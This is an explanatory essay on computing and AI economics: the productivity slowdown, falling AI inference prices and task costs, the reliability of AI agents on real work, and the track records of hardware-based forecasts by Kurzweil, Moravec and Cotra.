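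Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 was costing the United States about $3 trillion of output a year by 2015. He found that estimates of the unmeasured value of digital services fell far short of that, and that productivity growth slowed in many rich countries, whether or not they used computers heavily. Mismeasurement may hide some of the benefits of computing, but it could explain the slowdown only if it had become much worse after 2004.

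A second explanation is that companies benefit from computers only after they reorganise their work. Paul David argued this in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with electric motors. Factories gained little from replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The larger gains came some forty years after the first power stations opened, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The cloud similarly requires workers with new skills and makes programming errors more expensive, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020).

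In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describe the effect on the statistics. If a company moves 10 of its 100 workers from serving customers to designing a new system, output falls by 10% while hours stay the same. Measured productivity falls because the statistics don't count the half-built system as output. When the ten workers return and everyone produces 20% more than at the start, productivity appears to rise by a third. On a chart, it dips and then climbs, like the letter J. After adjusting for hidden investment linked to computers and software, they estimated that American productivity, measured relative to both labour and capital, was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than in official figures.

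That estimate concerns the level of productivity, so it doesn't by itself explain why growth slowed after 2004. The theory is also hard to disprove without good data on the hidden investment, because its supporters can interpret a weak decade as the dip it predicts and a strong decade as the later recovery.

Computers may also have been too small a part of the economy to raise growth more. Economists estimate how much a type of equipment adds to growth by multiplying its share of national income by the growth rate of its quantity. If income from computers is 1% of national income and the amount of computing grows by 20% a year, computers add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. This is similar to Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a program that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole, because haircuts, nursing and building work still take about as long as before.

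The boom fits this account fairly well. Companies bought far more computers, and Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to making and using information technology. Robert Gordon argues that growth then fell back because computers had already transformed offices and shops about as much as they were going to. David's comparison with electric motors suggests instead that a new technology can bring another surge when companies learn to organise work around it. Both views are consistent with the same decades of exponential progress in hardware.

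## Are AI services becoming cheaper, more reliable and more productive?

Buyers of cloud computing received only part of the saving from cheaper hardware. In AI, the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen much faster than the cost of computing. But customers want finished work, and its cost also depends on how much text a system produces, how often it fails, and how long someone spends checking the result.

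### Tokens, scores and finished tasks

AI companies usually charge by the token, counting both the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. For a customer who retries until the work is right, the average cost is:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / chance of success

If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a task uses 20 times as many, the task costs twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, although the tasks also became much longer. The number grew partly because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

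The cost of reaching a given test score can fall even if no company cuts the price of an existing model. Suppose a company sells a large model for $10 per million tokens, then launches a small one for $1 that gets the same score with the same number of tokens. The large model still costs $10, but reaching that score now costs a tenth as much.

### How fast is the price of a score falling?

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach various scores on six tests. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. N47's *The AI price collapse has only just begun* (2026) gives Epoch's median as a factor of 50 a year. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Epoch's fitted line falls by a factor of 40 a year. The first and last prices, $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, imply a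 factor of about 27 a year. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

These figures leave out the growing number of tokens that models use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included it by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 5× a year on GPQA Diamond and 12× a year on competition maths. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 4.7× a year, but it was based on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

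Those estimates use only models that beat earlier ones on score or price. This suits a customer who always switches to the best deal, but it biases the estimates towards fast declines. Across all models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of 3.8 a year. Across all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it fell by a factor of only 1.2, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

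Cheaper hardware explains little of the decline in the price of a given GPQA score. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the same computing costs 30% less each year, which accounts for about a fifth of the decline on a logarithmic scale. They attribute most of the rest to better methods, and some to competition. A forecast based on hardware costs would have been much too cautious, because it would have had the price halve in two years, while at the measured rate it fell 28-fold.

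Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games has dropped 47% a quarter since 2023, a 13-fold fall each year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall.

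That example is far from typical, since 13× a year gives only a 47-fold fall in 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a score first becomes attainable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost falls 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75× and 5× a year. One explanation is that a new ability commands a high price until competitors catch up. Extrapolating from the first few months therefore overestimates how far the price of a new ability will fall.

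Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, say this fall in price is six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. *The price of AI is crashing*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the computing data in this comparison end in 2001. Developers may also tune their models to popular tests, in which case the price of reaching a given test score would fall faster than the price of useful work.

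### Why one index falls by only 40% a year

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline using a method that statisticians developed for computers. Zhu estimates each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, relates list prices to capability, and tracks the price of a token at constant capability. That price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026.

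The entire decline came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as older ones. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short period "supports no forecast of later ones".

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. That is close to Zhu's rate.

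| Source | What is priced | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9× to 900× |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a test at a given score | 5× to 10× |
| Du | A token within a market tier | 1.6× to 1.9× |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability, across the market | 1.7× |

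Switching to cheaper models explains only part of the gap between Roodman's and Zhu's estimates. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest sufficiently capable model, prices still fell by just 1.6× to 2.3× a year. Zhu's index measures the price per token, so it leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. If a new model costs twice as much per token but needs only a fifth as many tokens, the same work costs 60% less. The two estimates also cover different periods.

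Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. The estimated price rises by about 120% a year with a rolling seven-month window, but falls by about 38% with a thirteen-month window, which covers fewer and later months. Both margins of error include no change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Without monthly measurements of token use, nobody can say with confidence whether, or how fast, completed tasks are getting cheaper across the market.

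### The best models stay expensive

Old abilities became cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their tests rose by 3× to 18× a year. List prices haven't fallen steadily either. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), from the investment firm Wing, reports that the price of flagship models fell from $30 to $1.25 per million tokens, then rose to about $5 with GPT-5.5.

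The last few points on a test are usually the most expensive. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about analogue circuits, a customer could get about 88% on 150 answers for under $3 and 95% for about $8. Another 3.5 points cost a further $20, about eight times as much per point as going from 88% to 95%. The cost of a given score fell sharply over time, but the median price of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. For the same question, the price rose because answers got longer faster than tokens got cheaper.

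Switching models can reduce the cost of a task as much as years of falling prices. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's Astra and $0.055 with the open-weight model GLM, a 154-fold difference. Prices falling 13-fold a year would take about two years to drop by as much. Using several cooperating agents instead of one multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model.

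Sellers also keep some of the savings. Wing cites an estimate that Anthropic's profit margin on running its models rose from about 38% to 70% of the price in a year. At a constant price, the cost of serving a customer would have roughly halved while the customer saved nothing. Competition may eventually force sellers to pass on more of this saving, but the timing depends on the market rather than on chips.

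The high price is temporary for customers whose needs stay fixed, but those who always want the best model have kept paying high prices. Ord worries that the longest tasks will become too expensive to automate. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees, arguing that costs rose because models took on longer tasks. At the task length where models succeed half the time, it argues, a task still costs about 3% of what a person would charge, a share that has not risen as models have improved.

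Redwood's figure is reassuring about computing costs, but it leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. For example, a person might charge $1,000 for a ten-hour job that an AI can attempt for $30. If the AI succeeds half the time, a success takes two attempts on average. If someone paid $100 an hour needs an hour to check each attempt, the finished job costs $260. If each check takes five hours, the job costs $1,060, and it would still cost $1,000 if the AI were free.

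### How small errors compound

If a system has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To reach 90% over 20 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

Small gains per step can therefore greatly extend what a system can do. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, its chance of completing the task drops to a half after about 13 steps, compared with about 27 steps at 97.5%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can finish, so if the error rate falls by a steady percentage, task length grows exponentially. This may partly explain why METR's time horizons have grown exponentially.

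The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't correct them. Checking and retrying change the result considerably. The table assumes one retry whenever a check finds an error, and no false alarms.

| Checking | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Finds half of all errors | 97.4% | 59% |
| Finds every error | 99.75% | 95% |

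Retries don't help if a system makes the same mistake each time. OpenAI reports a test in which models had to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The comparison model went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If its errors had been independent, it would have reached about 96%, so most of its failures were evidently due to tasks it could not do rather than bad luck.

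Retrying also requires a reliable way to check the result, which many kinds of work lack. Better models may learn to find more of their own errors, which would make this problem temporary. It will probably last longer where success depends on someone's judgement, or where a mistake, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, has consequences before anyone notices.

### How reliable are AI systems in real work?

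The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects acceptably when the index came out. Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for the company's Opus 4.8. Some of the gain may come from better software supporting the newer models.

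That is more than a sixfold improvement, but the client would still reject about five projects in six. The rapid rise suggests that the lag may be temporary. Still, a business that needs every project delivered can't replace a freelancer with an AI that does acceptable work on 15.8% of them. Even at 50%, it couldn't do so without a cheap way to identify the unacceptable work.

Models also fall well short in other tests of realistic work. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two leaders on its capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The College Fix reports on a University of California, Berkeley test of more than 1,500 professional tasks from 55 occupations. Models scored below 25% overall, and every leading agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest group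 of tasks.

Failures often come from details that look minor. When an Epoch AI researcher asked OpenAI's browsing agent, ChatGPT Atlas, to copy an article onto two websites, it copied part of the text to one of them but handled the footnotes badly. Someone who has to find and fix the footnotes may save little time, even if the agent copied most of the article correctly.

Results are much better for short tasks with a clear goal. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, connected models to 17 business programs, including Gmail and Salesforce. Fable 5 completed all 47 tasks and GLM-5.2 completed 45. The test comes from Composio, which sells such connections and so has an interest in good results. The sample is also small, so a system that fails 6% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing all 47 tasks. If a job needed 20 such tasks,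 that system would finish only 29% of jobs without an error.

Models are also getting faster at this sort of work. OpenAI says Astra scored 72.6% on a test of everyday computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But a system that fails more than a quarter of the time still needs supervision. METR's time horizons are likewise much shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so customers can rely on a new ability only some time after it is first reported.

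### From more code to more software

Programming is the best place to look for output gains, because programmers adopted AI early and software leaves detailed records. A study by He and colleagues (2026) found pull requests, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review, at 2.09 times the baseline. But a pull request is an intermediate product, since someone still has to review it and it may fix a bug that AI introduced.

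Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the 180% figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

Amdahl's law can reproduce that pattern. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by 30%, coding would have made up about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than about 56%, unless AI also sped up planning, reviewing and testing. This estimate is rough, because more coding activity doesn't always mean faster coding, and programmers may have used AI to write code that nobody needed.

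The gap between code and releases could shrink as AI takes over more testing and reviewing. The gap between releases and downloads may last longer. People have limited time to try new programs, so doubling the supply of software doesn't double its use. Some extra software, such as a tool a company builds for its own staff, may still be valuable without attracting downloads.

### Do companies earn more?

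More companies are using AI, but fewer than half report any effect on profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The survey relies on what managers report, and many of them can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that year.

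Adoption across the economy has risen more gradually. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's survey, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That is fast for a business technology but much slower than the growth in AI computing. The survey counts a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised around AI, so it could miss a large increase in how heavily firms use AI.

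Some evidence suggests that customers are starting to benefit. Highfill and Samuels found in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that American industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials. This association doesn't show that AI caused the lower prices, since industries that were already cutting costs may also have adopted AI more readily.

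Epoch AI estimates that official statistics also understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by companies that design chips but don't manufacture them, mainly Nvidia. That is about ten times the correction Byrne and colleagues found for cloud companies' servers. But the estimate covers the production of AI hardware, so it is weak evidence about whether the companies using AI have become more productive.

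The delay in profits is probably temporary for some firms. Like firms that adopted earlier computers, they may have to redesign their work, and pay for the redesign, before they benefit. For other firms the delay could last, because competitors buy the same tools and pass the savings on to customers. In that case AI would raise productivity without raising profits, and the McKinsey figure would not reflect the gain.

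### What revenue growth shows

Customer spending is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading. Wing reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $65 billion in 19 months, doubling about every three months. OpenAI's rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to a reported $40 billion or more by August 2026. In April, Epoch AI reported that use of Anthropic's Claude had risen by more than 40%, although Claude was still used far less than ChatGPT.

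Businesses don't usually keep spending more on a tool that doesn't help them. Because prices have fallen, usage must also have grown faster than revenue, at least for older abilities. Surveys of profits and counts of software releases may therefore miss much of the value, such as time saved on tasks that nobody records.

However, revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. Some are experimenting, and some may be buying it mainly because their competitors do. Revenue is also a poor guide to sellers' profits, because supplying AI is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

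AI revenue can also grow rapidly while its effect on the economy remains small. The two companies' combined revenue is about $105 billion a year, or 0.35% of US output. Even if every dollar of revenue produced two dollars of extra output, all in the United States, US output would be only 0.7% higher, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects growth. But four more doublings would bring their revenue to about $1.7 trillion a year, nearly 6% of current US output. Customers could hardly keep paying that much without gains large enough to show up in productivity statistics, so either those gains will appear or revenue growth will slow sharply.

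## How have long-range forecasts based on hardware trends turned out?

For decades, forecasters have used computing trends to predict what would happen by specific dates, many of which have now passed. Kurzweil's record is the best documented. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He has graded the 2009 predictions himself, and volunteers have graded both sets.

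### How many of Kurzweil's predictions came true?

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions he had made for 2009. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%.

He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it would probably come true within the next year or two. His example was his bet that by 2029 a computer would pass a Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in a text conversation with a judge. If a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the bet, but he thought his vision of the future would still be essentially correct because his critics expected that to take centuries.

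Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had given himself a higher mark, rating 102 of the 108 predictions he counted in the same book as correct or essentially correct. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders with no stake in the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers made 531 ratings. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 assessors.

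| Who graded | Predictions | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 1% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

The table counts "weakly true" as right and "weakly false" as wrong. It leaves out undecided and partially correct predictions, as well as the two that Kurzweil first thought were about ten years off. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the full split for 2019 as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

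By the main volunteer count, slightly under half of the ten-year predictions came true, and about a quarter of the twenty-year ones did. Armstrong was generous about dates for the ten-year predictions. By his account, a prediction for 2009 counted as true if it came true by 2011.

### Why the grades differ so much

Most of the disagreement is about words such as "common". Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, but to get close to a dozen he counted the printer on a person's desk and pointed out that many devices contained more than one processor.

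Armstrong told his volunteers to judge the predictions as a reader in 1999 would have understood them, and to give no credit for ambiguity. A reader told in 1999 to expect computers in jewellery would probably not have pictured a phone in a jacket.

Sometimes the facts are also in dispute. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and later marked the prediction correct. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, and cited a market survey's forecast that they would reach about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and only 6% of the rest of the chip market.

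Rennie's broader complaint was that Kurzweil attached doubtful claims to sound ones. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that people would mainly use portable computers, that these would be much lighter and thinner, and that they would come in many shapes, but he added a doubtful claim about jewellery. The score for such a passage depends on whether the grader marks its claims separately or together. Suppose a passage makes three independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being right. If the grader marks each claim separately, the average score is 70%. If all three must be right, the passage passes about 34% of the time.

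Splitting a forecast into separate predictions can also add some that are easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and his next prediction was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded both marked the first false and the second true. Anyone who expected roads to stay the same would also have got the second one right.

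Counting each prediction separately can also exaggerate failure. All the assessors of Kurzweil's 2019 list agreed that five statements were false. All five were about virtual reality, and they included predictions of phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Because these predictions relied on the same technology, Kurzweil's mistake about it was counted five times.

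The volunteers' figures therefore have a wide margin of error. Two groups with nearly the same instructions produced scores of 42% and 30%, and most statements in the second group had only one grader. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that volunteers may also miss recent products that Kurzweil knew about. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 42% and Kurzweil's 86%. To reach his figure, a reader has to accept the loosest meaning of nearly every phrase in the predictions.

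It is also unclear what score would be impressive. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, since the predictions were specific and did not have yes-or-no answers. But he could not calculate the chance rate, and the fairest comparison would be with other well-informed people writing in 1999. The two statements about 2019 with the highest average scores were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption. The second was a good prediction for its time, but neither follows from a trend in computing power.

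### Hardware, devices and software

Kurzweil's method should work best for raw computing power, and his forecast for 2009 was close. In 1999, he predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. By 2009, a $500 Nvidia graphics card had a peak of 0.9 trillion, which left $500 for the rest of the machine. Few programs reached that peak, but the forecast was right to within a small factor.

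He also expected the fastest supercomputers of 2009 to reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, which was his estimate for the human brain. IBM's Roadrunner reached a little over one petaflop, and IBM's 20-petaflop Sequoia began operating in 2012. The forecast was too high by a factor of more than ten but only three years early. When a quantity grows this fast, a forecast's error can look much smaller when stated in years than when stated as an amount.

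The hardware forecast for 2019 was much less accurate. Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain's 20 quadrillion calculations per second. The blog post *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* compares this with a device that performs 27.2 trillion, about 735 times fewer. That comparison is a little unfair, because $4,000 in 1999 money would buy several graphics cards, and chips designed for neural networks do more calculations by using less precise numbers. But even by Kurzweil's own 2025 figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, $4,000 worth of chips would reach only a tenth of the target, or about a fifth after adjusting for inflation.

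Kurzweil's forecast went wrong because he assumed that the growth rate itself would keep rising, and it did not. His figures, a trillion calculations per $1,000 in 2009 and 20 quadrillion per $4,000 in 2019, required a 5,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling every ten months. A doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold improvement.

Kurzweil's predictions about devices were even less accurate. He predicted that by 2019 people would routinely wear three-dimensional displays in glasses or contact lenses, and that computers would be largely invisible. For 2009 he had said only that displays built into eyeglasses "are also used", which he could mark as correct because a few companies and army units had them. His predictions about biology also did poorly. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes a prediction that life expectancy would exceed 100, but in the United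 States it was 78.9 years.

Software is harder to judge. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer and would routinely deal with businesses through animated characters that understood speech. He rated both predictions only "partially correct", although the $1,000 computers had arrived on time. Enough computing power did not guarantee good enough software. Even good software would not have been enough to make people dictate most text, since many work in offices and on trains, where they would rather type.

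In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's earlier post argued that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Carbon nanotube chips were nowhere near practical use, but speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had all become practical in the previous few years, and neural networks were widely used. The commenter thought that nobody in 1999 could have predicted this by extrapolating the speech and translation methods of the day.

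That is one reader's impression rather than a count, and the reader excuses delays of about ten years in the predictions for 2009. But the reader correctly credits Kurzweil with expecting that, given enough computing power, researchers would find methods that learned from examples, even though he could not describe those methods in advance. More computing power helped less with devices. Comfortable glasses also need better optics and batteries, and people have to want to wear them.

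### Was he simply ten years early?

*Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* (Kling, 2017) reports that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had come true only in the few years before 2017, and that about half of his predictions for 2019 looked likely to come true between 2025 and 2030. It also reports that outcomes had often fallen short of the predictions and rarely exceeded them.

These dates suggest two simple corrections to Kurzweil's predictions. One is to add about eight years to every date. The other is to multiply every time span by 1.8, since his ten-year predictions took about eighteen years. The first moves his predictions for 2019 to 2027, and the second moves them to 2035. Kling's estimate of 2025 to 2030 fits the first better, but it was itself a forecast and applied to only half of the predictions. A correction that works for the software but not for the devices is also of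 limited use in deciding which to invest in.

Timing matters by Kurzweil's own standard. He began studying these trends because he noticed that most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. A company that launched a product for speaking computers in 2009 could easily have gone bankrupt by 2017.

### Human-level AI as a hardware threshold

Other forecasters estimate how much computing the brain does, extend the hardware trend to find when machines will match it, and predict human-level AI at about that time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early forecasts of this kind.

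In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement. He estimated that it makes about a million detections ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that level in the 2020s and make humanlike robots possible.

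Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children* (1988), he had used a figure of 10 trillion. He expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010 and $1,000 computers to reach it by 2030.

| Forecast | Estimate for the brain, per second | Expected hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | Supercomputers by 2010 | Passed about a hundredfold before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 computers by 2030 | Passed by 2025 |
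| Moravec, 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap computers in the 2020s | Passed by 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 20 quadrillion | $4,000 computers by 2019 | Not reached by 2025 |

The comparison is rough because a computer instruction in 1988 differs from a low-precision operation on a modern AI chip. Still, Moravec's hardware forecasts were good and even somewhat cautious. The supercomputers of 2009 had far more power than he thought human-level intelligence required, but they showed no sign of it.

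The thresholds also differ. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 2,000 times Moravec's first one, a difference of 11 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, the two estimates give dates 22 years apart, and better hardware forecasts can't narrow that gap.

The date Moravec forecast in 1998 looks better now than it did in 2010, because AI improved greatly in the 2020s. But his threshold concerns the computing power needed to run a mind, while today's systems also need vast amounts for training. He had also assumed robots that could see and move as people do. Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not enough and expected brain research to supply the software at about the same time. His date for human-level AI therefore relied on a second forecast that Moore's law could not support.

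### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computing it would take to train such a system, rather than to run it.

Her central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A person reaches adulthood in a little under 10⁹ seconds, so the computation a brain does while growing up gives one estimate of the training requirement, 10²⁴ FLOP. Another is 10⁴¹ FLOP, a rough total for the computation done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution. She gave most of the weight to several estimates between these extremes, based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain.

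She then estimated when someone could afford each amount:

affordable compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

Better algorithms lower the requirement every year. She combined her probabilities for the requirement with her forecasts for spending, prices and algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she changed her own median to about 2040.

Cotra's hardware forecast held up well. She assumed that computing per dollar would double about every two and a half years, or grow 32% a year, and Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips are 35% and 49% a year. Her forecast for algorithms was further off. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years gives a fourfold reduction over five years, while Epoch's estimate of a threefold reduction each year gives a 243-fold reduction.

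The range of requirements matters even more. The compute requirement based on the whole of evolution is 17 powers of ten larger than the one based on a childhood. With training compute growing 5× a year, covering that range would take about 24 years. At 1.49× a year, the recent growth in performance per dollar, it would take almost a century.

Developers passed the lower end of the range, 10²⁴ FLOP, soon after Chinchilla, and the resulting models were useful but not transformative. Cotra had expected this. She doubted that engineers could match the efficiency of a child's learning, so she gave the childhood estimate only 5% of the weight and adjusted it upwards.

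Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected forecasts that date human-level AI by comparing computers with brains in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. In his view, the compute required for human-level AI depends on the method, and anyone who knew the right method would be close to building it. He cited Moravec as someone who had already made this kind of forecast.

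Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was more useful for setting limits than for choosing a date. If evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, a comparable amount of computing might be enough even if researchers found no better method. On that view, the forecast supports the claim that transformative AI is likely this century but is much less informative about which decade.

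Karnofsky's defence is reasonable, but it removes most of the method's appeal, because people who cite a brain-based threshold usually want a date. The upper limit is also less secure than it looks, since repeating evolution would require simulating an environment as well as brains, and nobody knows how much computing that would take.

Kurzweil forecast in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. The ratings of existing chess programs had been rising steadily for years, so the forecast didn't require an estimate of the brain's computing power. There was no such record for general intelligence.

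Forecasters who lack a hardware trend to extrapolate tend to disagree. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to older predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

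### Do computing forecasts beat other forecasts?

One forecaster's record can't show whether computing is easier to predict than other technologies. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included home computers, two-way pocket phones and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

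For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of the underlying components.

This is the best evidence that hardware trends help forecast products as well as chips. But Kahn and Wiener set themselves an easier task than Kurzweil did, because a product counted as a success if it arrived at any time in the 33 years before 2000. Cheap components made it very likely that home computers would appear at some point in that period. Much more has to go right for a particular product to become common by a particular year.

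Reviews of individual futurists have reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) relied on a study he had commissioned of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, in which Asimov did well and Heinlein did badly. Karnofsky concluded that the record gives no strong reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. A few months later, Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. The forecasters Luu found accurate had studied their subjects in detail, whereas Kurzweil had relied on exponential progress.

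The two reviews mostly cover different people and had different aims. Karnofsky wanted to know whether serious attempts to see decades ahead are hopeless, and a forecaster who is right about half the time is enough to show that they are not. Luu marked more strictly because he wanted to know which methods a reader should trust. His 7% for Kurzweil is far below the 24% to 42% from Armstrong's volunteers, which again shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the grader.

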